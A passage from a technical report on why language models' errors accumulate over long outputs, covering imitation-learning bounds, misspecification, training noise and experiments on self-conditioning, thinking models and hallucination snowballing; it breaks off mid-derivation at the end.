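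The simplest method of imitation learning is behavior cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in the states that the expert visited. Teacher forcing is behavior cloning with the log loss. In the car example, the weakness of this method is that the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back from the edge of the road, because a good driver seldom drifts toward it.

### How the cost can grow with the square of the length

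Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the learner's action differs from it with an average probability of $\varepsilon$ per step in the states the expert visits. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if a bad step has a cost of at most 1, the learner's total cost over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by an amount of order $\varepsilon T^2$.

To derive this, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability of a difference at step $t$ in the states that the expert reaches at that step. Until the first difference, the learner is in exactly the states where the expert would be. The chance that the first difference comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the learner may be in unfamiliar states, where $\varepsilon$ no longer tells us how it will behave. In the worst case it pays 1 at step $t$ and at every later step, or $T-t+1$ in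 total. Adding up over all the steps at which the first difference could come gives

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon T^2.$$

A car comes within a factor of about two of this limit if it leaves the road with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and never returns. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.001, it spends an average of 4.9 steps off the road in a 100-step drive and 18.8 in a 200-step drive, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the number of steps off the road.

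The number of lost steps grows linearly with $T$ only if the car can recover. Let $\mu$ be the most steps that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner also has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the states it reaches by itself, it loses at most $\mu\varepsilon T$ extra steps on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a car that loses three steps each time it leaves the road would lose an average of 0.3 steps in 100 and 0.6 in 200. Both conditions matter, because a program that has never learned to steer back may stay off the road even where returning is easy. The DAgger algorithm addresses this problem by letting the learner drive while the expert indicates the right action in each state the learner reaches.

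The growth is also linear if the task either succeeds or fails. Failure then counts as a total loss of 1, however early it happens, so the expected loss is the chance of failure, which is at most the sum of the $\varepsilon_t$, or $\varepsilon T$. LeCun's formula gives nearly the same result when $\varepsilon T$ is small. Exposure bias cannot make success less likely on a task where a single error causes failure, because the task has already failed by the time the model conditions on its own mistake. Exposure bias matters when an output can still succeed after some errors, or when users care how bad the rest of a failed output is.

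### Measurements on GPT-2

Arora and colleagues used these bounds to measure exposure bias in the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Since nobody can consult the true source of human text, they used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles as the expert. They took 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens from the same articles and let the original model continue each one, up to a total of 512 tokens.

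They defined the error at each token as the divergence between the predictions of the two models, and $\varepsilon$ as its average on human text. Over $T$ tokens of the model's own text, the errors would total $\varepsilon T$ without any accumulation and $\varepsilon T^2$ in the worst case. The actual total exceeded $\varepsilon T$ by 61 percent with greedy decoding, 39 percent with sampling at temperature 1, and 25 percent at temperature 1.2.

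Greedy text was also repetitive. About 90 percent of its four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 19 percent at a temperature of 1 and 3 percent in human text. In one continuation, the model repeatedly wrote that the British and the Americans had broken a blockade on 23 December. Sampling did better on this measure of error even though it sometimes picks poor tokens, because the measure compares the two models' predictions and does not count the poor tokens themselves.

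Arora and colleagues describe the growth as near-quadratic. The excess did rise roughly in proportion to length, which adds a quadratic term to the total, but the term was small. Errors accumulated, but the total was only 1.6 times the linear bound $\varepsilon T$ (an excess of 61 percent), while the quadratic bound would be hundreds of times $\varepsilon T$ for texts of this length.

The choice of expert also limits the evidence. The fine-tuned model had itself learned from human text, so its predictions may be a poor guide to how a person would continue a passage that has begun to repeat itself. GPT-2 is also far weaker than current models. Arora and colleagues mention work from 2019 that concluded the opposite, that language models can recover by themselves.

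The loss on human text had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error per token on that text, but only 0.40 with the average error per token on the model's own text, a finding that should apply more widely.

### When the length drops out of the bound

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, despite the quadratic bound, behavior cloning with the log loss is not necessarily a poor method for long tasks. Their result requires the model to be well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the expert exactly.

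Their bounds use a distance between whole outputs. Let $P$ be the expert's distribution over outputs and $Q$ the model's. The squared Hellinger distance between them is

$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_x \left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2,$$

where $x$ runs over all possible outputs. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 2 when they have no outputs in common. Let $J$ be the expected total reward and $R$ the largest possible total, which is 1 for a task that simply succeeds or fails. If the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, then

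$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{model}) \;\le\; 4R\,D_H^2(P,Q).$$

The length $T$ does not appear in this bound. If the distance is 0.01 and $R$ is 1, the model's success rate is at most 4 percentage points below the expert's, whether the output has 10 tokens or 10,000.

The proof uses the probability $\rho$ that the model and the expert disagree at least once in a whole output. If they never disagree, they earn the same reward, and otherwise their rewards differ by at most $R$, so the expected difference is at most $R\rho$. The probability $\rho$ is the same whether the expert or the model does the writing, because both have produced the same text up to their first disagreement. This avoids the problem of exposure bias, since the expert's own text is enough to determine $\rho$. Finally, Foster and colleagues show that $\rho$ is at most $4D_H^2$, which gives the bound.

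Training with the log loss makes this distance small because the sum of the log losses over an output is the negative log-likelihood of the whole output. Suppose a developer has $n$ complete demonstrations and chooses the best of $M$ candidate policies, one of which matches a deterministic expert. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{model}) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\ln(2M/\delta)}{n}.$$

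With a million candidate policies and $\delta$ = 0.05, about 14,000 demonstrations of any length guarantee a success rate within one percentage point of the expert's. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so this calculation illustrates the principle but doesn't give a useful figure for a real language model.

Human writers are not deterministic, since they can continue the same text in different ways. For a stochastic expert, the bound is

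$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{model}) \;\le\; \sqrt{6\sigma^2 D_H^2} \;+\; cR\ln(R/\eta)\,D_H^2 \;+\; \eta,$$

where $c$ is a constant, $R$ is at least 1 and $\eta$ can be any positive number below about 0.37. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices change the reward it can expect. It is never larger than the variance of the expert's total reward, which is at most $R^2$.

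The square root makes this bound weaker. If the expert succeeds half the time and the squared distance is 0.01, the first term alone can reach 12 percentage points. But if the expert always succeeds, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the first term disappears, however much the expert's wording varies in the training text.

### Why both bounds are correct

Ross and Bagnell's bound is stated in terms of the error rate per step, $\varepsilon$. For a given $\varepsilon$, the chance of any disagreement in the whole output, $\rho$, can be anywhere between $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon T$, depending on whether the errors fall in the same few outputs or are spread over many. In the worst case, where $\rho$ is close to $\varepsilon T$ and rewards accumulate at every step so that $R = T$, $R\rho$ is close to $\varepsilon T^2$, which matches their bound.

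Foster and colleagues changed the estimate of how small training makes the errors. The older analysis used the demonstrations to bound $\varepsilon$, then multiplied by $T$ to allow for the worst case. The newer one uses the same number of demonstrations to bound $\rho$ directly. If disagreements are spread evenly over the output, a fixed bound on $\rho$ means that the error rate per token must fall in proportion to $1/T$.

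The theorem does not imply that a model with a fixed error rate per token is as reliable on long outputs as on short ones, because the Hellinger distance in the bound grows with output length. In the earlier example of a 500-token answer with an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, the model succeeds 0.7 percent of the time. The squared Hellinger distance is 1.84 out of a possible 2, which is too large for the bound to rule out any failure rate.

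The guarantee also depends on using the same parameters at every step, as Transformers do. If each step had its own policy, the logarithm of the number of candidate policies would grow with $T$, and the guarantee would again depend on length. When rewards accumulate at every step, imitating a stochastic expert can still require a number of demonstrations proportional to $T^2$.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory with imitators that had the same architecture as their experts, so the models were well specified. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider, the difference in normalised reward between imitator and expert did not grow significantly as the horizon increased from 50 to 500 steps. In a text task, where small Transformers had to close brackets in the right order, the imitators did worse at longer horizons. This is probably because longer sequences required a more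 complicated policy, since the researchers' measure of complexity, based on the expert networks' parameters, also grew with length. Longer tasks can therefore be harder to learn even when the bound does not explicitly depend on length.

### When the model cannot match its source

A language model may be unable to reproduce its source because the network is too small, or because the source had information that the model lacks. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". The text's author can choose the primes first and multiply them to get the number. A model that writes from left to right has to factor the number, which computer scientists believe is infeasible for large enough numbers.

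When the network cannot represent the source exactly, the model is misspecified, and training can at best find the closest model that the network can represent. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token prediction may not find it. Even with unlimited data, the chosen model's squared Hellinger distance from the source can be about $T$ times the closest model's, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the output. For example, if the closest model has a squared distance of 0.0001 and the output has 1,000 tokens, training could select a model with a squared distance of about 0.1. The success rates of the model and the source differ by at most the unsquared distance, so the bound on this difference rises from 1 percentage point to about 32 (ignoring constant factors).

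A model with a lower average loss per token can still produce fewer correct long answers. Suppose that each prompt has one correct answer of 1,000 tokens, and a developer chooses between two models. Model A answers perfectly except on one prompt in 1,000, where it loses 5 nats at every token, so its average loss is 0.005 nats per token. Model B loses 0.004 nats at every token of every answer. B has the lower loss, so training favours it. But when answers are sampled, A gets 99.9 percent of the prompts right and B gets only $\exp(-4)$, or 1.8 percent. The log loss counts A's error at all 1,000 tokens of its bad answer, even though this is only one wrong answer.

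Rohatgi and colleagues then asked whether a better training method could avoid the problem. The table compares the squared distance that different methods can guarantee with the squared distance of the closest model.

| Method | Squared distance, relative to the closest model | Practicality |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction with log loss | About $T$ times, if the model never makes the source's tokens far too improbable | Efficient for the simple models in their analysis |
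| Any loss added up token by token | Order $T$ in the worst case | Varies |
| Training on blocks of $K$ tokens | About $T/K$ times | Cost rises steeply with $K$ |
| Comparing candidates on whole outputs | A constant number of times | Impractical for large models |

The last method, which uses a statistical tool called the ρ-estimator, shows that the training data contain enough information to avoid the amplification. However, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for a simple class of language models with fixed features, no computationally efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, or even to something that grows more slowly than every positive power of $T$. The proof assumes that a certain problem from cryptography is hard, and it leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve a factor such as the square root of $T$.

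The block-training algorithm learns the probabilities of $K$ tokens together, so errors can build up over only $T/K$ blocks. However, the data and computation it needs increase very quickly as the blocks get longer, and the proof covers only a vocabulary of two tokens.

These are worst-case results. In the example behind the second row of the table, the closest model's squared distance from the source is only $2^{-T}$. For an output of 100 tokens this is less than $10^{-30}$, so multiplying it by 100 would make no practical difference. But for the log loss specifically, there are also examples in which the amplified error is large.

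Cao and Vempala reach a more optimistic conclusion by setting an easier goal than matching whole outputs. They consider tests that examine $k$ tokens after a given piece of text to determine whether the model or the source wrote them. They prove that minimising next-token loss can produce a model that keeps the advantage of every test up to a chosen size within a small permitted limit $\alpha$. The theorem covers recurrent networks, an older design than the Transformer. The network's size depends on $k$ but not on document length, although the computation time it may need grows at least exponentially with $k$.

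A successful test would show how to improve the model. Making the sequences that the test flags less probable would lower the loss by at least $\alpha^2/(4k)$ nats per token, where $\alpha$ is the test's advantage and $k$ is the window length in tokens. If a slightly larger network cannot lower the loss by that much, no such test exists. For an advantage of 10 percentage points and windows of 100 tokens, the threshold is 0.000025 nats per token, so differences in loss far smaller than a hundredth of a nat can matter.

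Cao and Vempala's theorem limits the errors in the first $k$ tokens that a model adds to human text, because their definition has each window of $k$ tokens follow a passage from the source. They write that the result addresses accumulated error, since the guarantee holds for documents of any length. But it gives no direct guarantee about a window that follows thousands of the model's own tokens, where exposure bias would matter most.

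### Noise from training

A model capable of matching its expert may still fail to do so because of how it is trained. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a network's parameters using a small random batch of data at a time. Because the batches are random, the parameters jitter from one update to the next.

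Block and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert that controlled a simulated walking figure for 1,000 steps. To make the task as easy as they could, they used plenty of data, a deterministic expert and a network able to represent it. The loss on single actions fell smoothly during training, but the reward over whole walks fluctuated widely, even between consecutive updates. Neither using fresh data at every update nor changing the network's size stopped the fluctuations. Much larger batches or a rapidly falling learning rate reduced them, which suggests that noise in the updates caused them.

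Small deviations can compound in a physical system. A deviation that grows by 1 percent per step is about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps. Block and colleagues constructed a simple system in which the lost reward grows exponentially with the horizon while the loss stays small. Exponential growth is worse than Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound but does not contradict it, because the bound counts wrong actions, and a controller that is always slightly off is wrong at every step.

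They found a similar sensitivity in text. They trained a language model with 270 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had it continue the same story after successive updates, using greedy decoding. In the prompt, a boy called Tim and his dog Spot find a ball near a pit. For nine updates in a row, the model continued with a fight over the ball. After the next update, the two shared it, and two updates later a friendly frog jumped out of the pit with the ball. The loss barely changed over these updates.

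This is weaker evidence of harm than the walking experiment. The researchers measured how much the stories differed, and a story about a frog is no worse than one about a fight. On a task with one right answer, though, the same sensitivity could determine whether the model succeeds.

The theory of Foster and colleagues is consistent with these results. They show that if training stops short of the lowest possible loss, the bound on lost reward grows in proportion to the excess loss per sequence. An excess of 0.001 nats per token would be hard to see on a plot of the training loss, but over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 1 nat, enough to make the bound useless for a task that either succeeds or fails.

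Block and colleagues recommend using a running average of the parameters over many updates. This reduced the swings in every walking experiment and never made performance worse. It also lowered the loss and stabilised training in the language experiments. Some of the unreliability of a long output may therefore come from the update at which training happened to stop, and developers can reduce that part without more data or a larger network.

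### What only measurement can settle

It is unclear whether real language models are well specified, and Rohatgi and colleagues question whether their definition of misspecification is meaningful for models trained on internet text. Their guarantees require the closest model to be near the source over entire outputs. In a long document, even a small error at each token could put the closest model almost as far from the source as possible. The bound would then be true but uninformative, as with Pinsker's inequality.

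Researchers can look for signs of a mismatch by comparing a model's uncertainty about its own text with its loss on human text. If a model matched its source, the two would be equal on average at every position. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reports that they diverge in GPT-2 and an older recurrent network, which both become more uncertain as they write. It also describes a correction that removes this drift without raising perplexity, so two models with equal losses can drift by different amounts.

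The drift has not disappeared in more recent models. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly over a passage, while uncertainty about the models' own text rose. On Wikipedia articles and short stories, that uncertainty rose at similar rates in larger and smaller models. If limited capacity were the main cause, larger models should drift more slowly. The drift does not prove misspecification, because too little data or imperfect training could also produce a mismatch. Rising uncertainty also does not necessarily mean that the models made more mistakes.

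The proof for deterministic experts follows the model only until its first disagreement with the expert and assumes the worst case after that, so it cannot be used to predict whether a model that has made one mistake will correct it, carry on as before or make more. Finding out requires experiments that insert mistakes into a model's context and count the mistakes that follow.

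## Experiments on whether the error rate stays constant

Sinha and colleagues ran such an experiment on a task simple enough that mistakes are unambiguous. They wanted to test execution, the ability to carry out a given plan. They gave the models the plan and all the facts it required, so failures could not come from bad planning or missing knowledge.

### A running sum

The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word. The model looks up the word's number, adds it to the total so far and replies with only the new total. Four words from one of the researchers' dictionaries would produce the following turns.

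| Turn | Word | Number | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 |
| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 |

Suppose the model replies 67 in the second turn and 3 in the third. The third total is wrong, but 67 − 64 is 3, so the model has made only one mistake. Sinha's team therefore used two measures. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates its previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to that point.

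The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect in the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent task accuracy within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5 percent per turn to cause that drop, which is hard to reconcile with an almost perfect first turn. Turn accuracy also fell over successive turns, so the error rate rose.

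Part of the rise may occur because the additions get harder. The total starts at zero, so the first turn requires only a lookup, but after 100 turns the total is typically in the hundreds. When the researchers tested the operations separately, models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, even over many turns. They slowly got worse when they had to keep a total of numbers that the user supplied directly, and did even worse when they also had to look the numbers up. Models therefore seem to struggle to keep track of a changing total while doing something else.

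Larger models lasted longer, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size, although four sizes per family are too few to establish a scaling law. The task required no knowledge that the small models lacked, so the common explanation that large models do better because they know more does not apply here.

### Mistakes inserted into the history

Turn accuracy could fall because the context gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every version of the history has the same number of turns, so any difference in accuracy comes from the mistakes.

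Even with an error-free history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is the effect of long context. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong replies in that history increased, an effect called self-conditioning.

Increasing model size solved only one of these problems. When the history contained no errors, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect. But these models also became less accurate as the researchers inserted more mistakes into the history. The researchers suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict likely continuations. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns. The same ability lets a model learn a task from correct examples in its prompt.

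Like exposure bias, self-conditioning cannot cause a run's first mistake, so it does not explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50 percent task accuracy so early. The early failures must come from the model's basic error rate and from whatever makes later turns harder even when the history contains no errors.

Showing the model only its most recent turns improved its performance. This works for the running sum because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns, but few real tasks are like that. The researchers also asked models to recheck their previous total in every turn. This helped the Gemma models early on, but the extra text quickly filled their context, and performance collapsed sooner.

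### The effect of thinking

Developers use reinforcement learning to train thinking models to write a long chain of reasoning before each answer. When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong.

The researchers offer two possible reasons why errors in the history did not make the thinking models worse. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, which may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The models also did not refer to their earlier replies while thinking, so wrong replies had little chance to mislead them. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the Gemma models still got worse as the researchers added errors to the history.

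Thinking also lets a model do far more in one turn. Models received a list of words all at once, and their score was the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without any written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six words. The thinking models of 2025 handled much longer lists. The last column, added for this report, gives the constant error rate that would produce each result.

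| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 |

The results date from 2025 and should not be taken as the limits of current models.

Other experiments suggest that thinking protects a model less well when it has to read the mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before writing their own. On hard problems from mathematics competitions, most of the open models scored about 10 to 20 percentage points lower. On ten problems from AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B scored 65 percent with no wrong solution in its context, 41 percent with one and 30 percent with two.

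The strongest models lost much less accuracy. After reading one wrong solution, GPT-5 stayed at 88 percent on those ten problems and Gemini 3 Pro at 99 percent, though on 13 problems from AIME 2025 GPT-5 lost about six points and Gemini 3 Pro about four. Telling the open models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to make 24, their new attempts also resembled the wrong one in structure, even though they were trying to find a different answer.

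The results of the two experiments can both be correct because the tasks differ. In the running-sum task, a thinking model can ignore its earlier replies and calculate the sum from the words. Cheng and colleagues made their models study the wrong solution, as a model must when it revises its own draft.

Models also differ in how easily mistakes in the context mislead them. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares accuracy on spatial puzzles with and without two earlier wrong replies. For GPT-4.1, the two accuracies were almost unrelated across puzzles (a rank correlation of 0.13), so after the wrong replies it was hardly more likely to solve a puzzle it normally solved than one it normally failed. The correlations for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 0.52 and 0.73, which suggests that they kept more of their usual strengths. However, these correlations don't measure how much accuracy fell.

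Thinking does not help with every repetitive task. In *SepSeq*'s (2026) tests of exact copying, a Qwen3 model without thinking copied lists of up to 256 numbers without error, but the thinking version of the same model began to fail on medium-length lists.

### Multiplication and logic puzzles in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an influential earlier study, tested OpenAI's models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 percent of the time, and accuracy on all three tasks fell almost to zero as the problems got larger.

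To find out where the errors arose, the researchers drew each calculation as a graph in which every intermediate result depends on earlier ones. A local error is a wrong calculation from correct inputs, and a propagation error is a correct calculation from wrong inputs. The share of fully correct results fell sharply with depth in the graph, and propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. Much of the decline came from earlier mistakes that the models carried forward. This shows that errors accumulate, but not that models make new ones at a rising rate.

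The model sometimes reached the correct final answer despite a wrong intermediate result. When it multiplied a four-digit by a two-digit number in problems it had not seen in training, 82 percent of its correct final answers had at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some products without being able to derive them.

They also proved that success decays exponentially if the error rate is constant, even if a wrong result sometimes becomes right again by luck. Let $e$ be the error rate per step, $c$ the highest chance of such a lucky recovery and $s_n$ the probability that the result after $n$ steps is right. Then

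$$s_n \le (1-e)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1}),$$

and the limit on success approaches $c/(c+e)$ as $n$ grows. With an error rate of 1 percent and a recovery chance of 0.1 percent, this is about 9 percent. The proof assumes a constant error rate, so it cannot serve as evidence for one. It also treats recovery as an accident, whereas later models can look for their mistakes.

The scores are for models from 2023, but another result may hold up longer. After training on up to 1.8 million examples of a task, GPT-3 was almost perfect on problem sizes it had seen and failed on larger ones. If longer problems are also less familiar, the error rate can rise with length for that reason alone.

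### Repeating one operation

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* tests more directly whether the error rate is constant, and reports sharp drops in accuracy. In the simplest task, a model replaces each letter of a string with the next one in the alphabet. With an alphabet of A to D, ADBAA becomes BACBB. The other tasks are adding long numbers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. To multiply the strings, the model applies a small multiplication table at each position and keeps track of one overall factor. The models, which included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no access to tools such as a calculator.

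The researchers measured how often the whole answer was right at each length and obtained 19 curves, one for each combination of model and task setting. A constant rate of independent errors fitted none of them, because accuracy dropped faster than exponentially. They describe the curves with the formula

$$P(\text{success}) = \exp\left(-\beta_0\, N\, \alpha^{N-1}\right),$$

where $N$ is the length, $\beta_0$ is the basic error rate and $\alpha$ is the factor by which the rate grows with each additional position. If $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary exponential decay. The fitted values lay between 1.003 and 1.10.

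Suppose that $\beta_0$ is 0.0004 and $\alpha$ is 1.03. The chance of success is then 92 percent at a length of 50, 47 percent at 100 and practically zero at 200. A constant error rate that also gave 47 percent at 100 would give 22 percent at 200. Several other two-parameter formulas fit the data about equally well, so the experiments establish that success drops faster than it would at a constant error rate, but not that it follows this particular equation.

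They also don't show where in an answer the errors occur. The error rate might rise from the beginning of an output to its end, as turn accuracy fell in the running sum, or it might be higher at every position when the problem is longer. Both would give the same success rate for whole answers. The researchers also put ten problems into each prompt, so a model that worked on strings of 100 letters had to write 1,000 letters.

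Splitting the task also tests whether the error rate is constant. If errors were independent and their rate constant, splitting a long string into two halves would not change the chance of getting both right, because the model would take the same number of steps with the same risk at each. In the example above, however, splitting would raise the chance of success at a length of 100 from 47 to 84 percent. On the quantum task, splitting raised the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded half the time from about 80 positions to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash often made mistakes when it put the parts back together, so splitting helped it only when the researchers ignored the overall factor.

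### Separate error rates within one task

An overall error rate can hide that different abilities fail at different times. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on keeping a ledger for 400 steps. At each step, the model received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to write how many records it had processed, copy the code and add the numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's earlier answers stayed in its context.

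| Part of the task | Error rate during the run | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting duplicates | 0.19% per step before step 200, 1.1% after | Rises |
| Copying the code and adding the numbers | 0.37% to 0.49% per step throughout | Roughly level |
| Counting the records | No errors in 8,000 steps | Level at zero |

The figures come from 20 runs on one machine, and a second machine gave similar results. The error rate for copying and adding looks level, but the data are also consistent with it having doubled.

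The model was no worse late in the run at spotting a code repeated from 5 or 40 steps before. Its extra errors were of two other kinds. It missed codes repeated from 150 or 300 steps before, which can only occur late in a run, and it more often reported new codes as duplicates, with 1 such false alarm in 3,860 new records before step 200 and 39 in 3,740 afterwards. *Unable to Forget* (2025) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, models retrieved the current value of an item less accurately the more often the text had updated it, and the effect did not depend on the length of the text. Old entries in the ledger may also interfere with new ones.

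Self-conditioning is probably not the whole cause of the rise. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the error rate still increased, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, though five errors are too few to be conclusive. Larger models were much better at spotting duplicates. Late in the run, the rate of first errors per step was 1.3 percent for the model with 8 billion parameters, 0.16 percent for the one with 14 billion and 0.05 percent for the one with 32 billion.

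The counter, which had previously made no errors, went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The data showed no decline in copying or adding. Providing a list of codes already seen, which should have helped the model, also made the counter fail.

Serval also added 10 to one of the model's counts. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting correctly from the wrong number and never corrected it. This is purely a propagation error, because one mistake makes every later count wrong even though the model makes no further mistakes. A reminder of the true count before each record brought the model back to the correct count within two steps, but a single reminder often did not.

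### False claims that lead to more false claims

Errors can also multiply in ordinary prose. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether 9677 is a prime number. The models answered yes or no in the first word more than 95 percent of the time and explained their answer afterwards. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 was not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factorization. When asked separately whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it answered no.

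When shown its false supporting claims in isolation, GPT-4 recognised 87 percent of them as false, and ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of its own. The models had the information to avoid most of these claims but still generated them to be consistent with a wrong answer, which Zhang and colleagues call snowballing.

The study's questions almost force a second error. Once a model has said that a prime number is not prime, every factorisation it can offer is false, so it must either take back its answer or make another mistake. The models seldom took back their answers, but this does not show that one false statement makes unrelated statements less reliable.

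Asking the models to think step by step before answering reduced the error rate to zero on questions about American senators, to at most 10 percent on prime numbers, and to at most 30 percent on flight connections. Thinking models reason before answering by default, so they should be less prone to this kind of premature commitment. But when step-by-step reasoning did go wrong, GPT-4 still snowballed in about 95 percent of cases.

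In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) made a similar measurement on newer open models that wrote long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model he examined, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false right after a false claim as right after a true one. The ratio rose with model size, to 1.71 for the model with 8 billion parameters. He concludes that bigger models are less reliable because their errors compound faster.

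After a true claim, the chance of a false one was 74 percent in the smallest model and 29 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model. Multiplying by the ratios gives about 80 and 50 percent after a false claim. His own figures therefore support a milder conclusion. A mistake raises the larger model's error rate by a larger factor, but that model is still more reliable than the smallest one, whether or not it has just made a mistake.

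The error rate also rises over the course of a whole answer. On one set of questions, the share of false claims made by Qwen3-0.6B rose from 63 percent at the beginning of an answer to about 72 percent at the end. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 11 to about 28 percent. Some of the increase may come from the order of the facts, since a biography usually starts with the best-known ones and gets to obscure details later. Neighbouring claims can also be false together because they concern the same obscure detail. Chakrabarti compared claims within answers that contained both true and false ones, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

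### From synthetic tasks to real work

None of these experiments found an error rate that clearly fell as the output grew. This is evidence against the idea that more context makes each further step less error-prone, although the tasks gave the model unusually little to learn from its context. Unlike a running sum, a long program or report often contains earlier definitions and decisions that make later choices easier.

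The synthetic tasks also leave out most of what makes real work difficult. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Real actions differ in difficulty, and an agent may deviate from a plan and still succeed. It may also have tools that let it add up 2,000 numbers with a one-line program, so the absolute lengths in these studies are weak evidence of how much work a model can do.

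These experiments are useful because they separate causes that occur together in practice. An agent on its hundredth action has a long context, a history of mistakes and often a harder problem than it started with. Sinha's team read records of failed agent runs and judged that 20 to 48 percent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. That estimate is subjective, and without the errors inserted in the running-sum experiment, it would be hard to tell whether the earlier mistakes had caused the later ones.

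Whether a mistake can be undone matters most. In the running-sum experiments, a run with one wrong total counts as a failure, even if the model later returns to the right total. A programmer can fix a bug an hour later with little extra work. The measured horizons are therefore too short for such work, provided that somebody notices the mistake.

But a mistake in real work can be harder to get rid of, because it may have changed something outside the text. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model took over from another agent that had been filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, and had entered a wrong value. The researchers changed what the history said about the mistake but left the wrong value in the grid. They then counted how many of the next few unfinished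 entries the model got right. These entries usually included the wrong one.

| What the history contained | Entries right |
|---|---|
| The original mistake | 50% |
| The mistake rewritten as a correct action | 44% |
| The mistake and an empty note | 51% |
| The mistake and a note giving the correct value | 66% |

Removing mistakes from the history made matters worse here, although self-conditioning suggests it should help. It does help in the running sum, where the total exists only in the history. Here, the rewritten history contained the correct value but also implied that nothing remained to be fixed. The comparison is imperfect, since the models had only 24 steps and often used them all, and the note and the rewritten action differed in more than whether they were true. Still, an agent has to know that an error exists to repair it in a grid, a database or a program.

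## How checking and repair change the arithmetic

If a system can find and repair its mistakes, its chance of success need not fall to zero as the task gets longer. In the two-state model that Miranda proposes to test, a run that is on track goes off with probability $e$ at each step, and a run that is off track returns with probability $r$. If $s_n$ is the chance of being on track after $n$ steps, then

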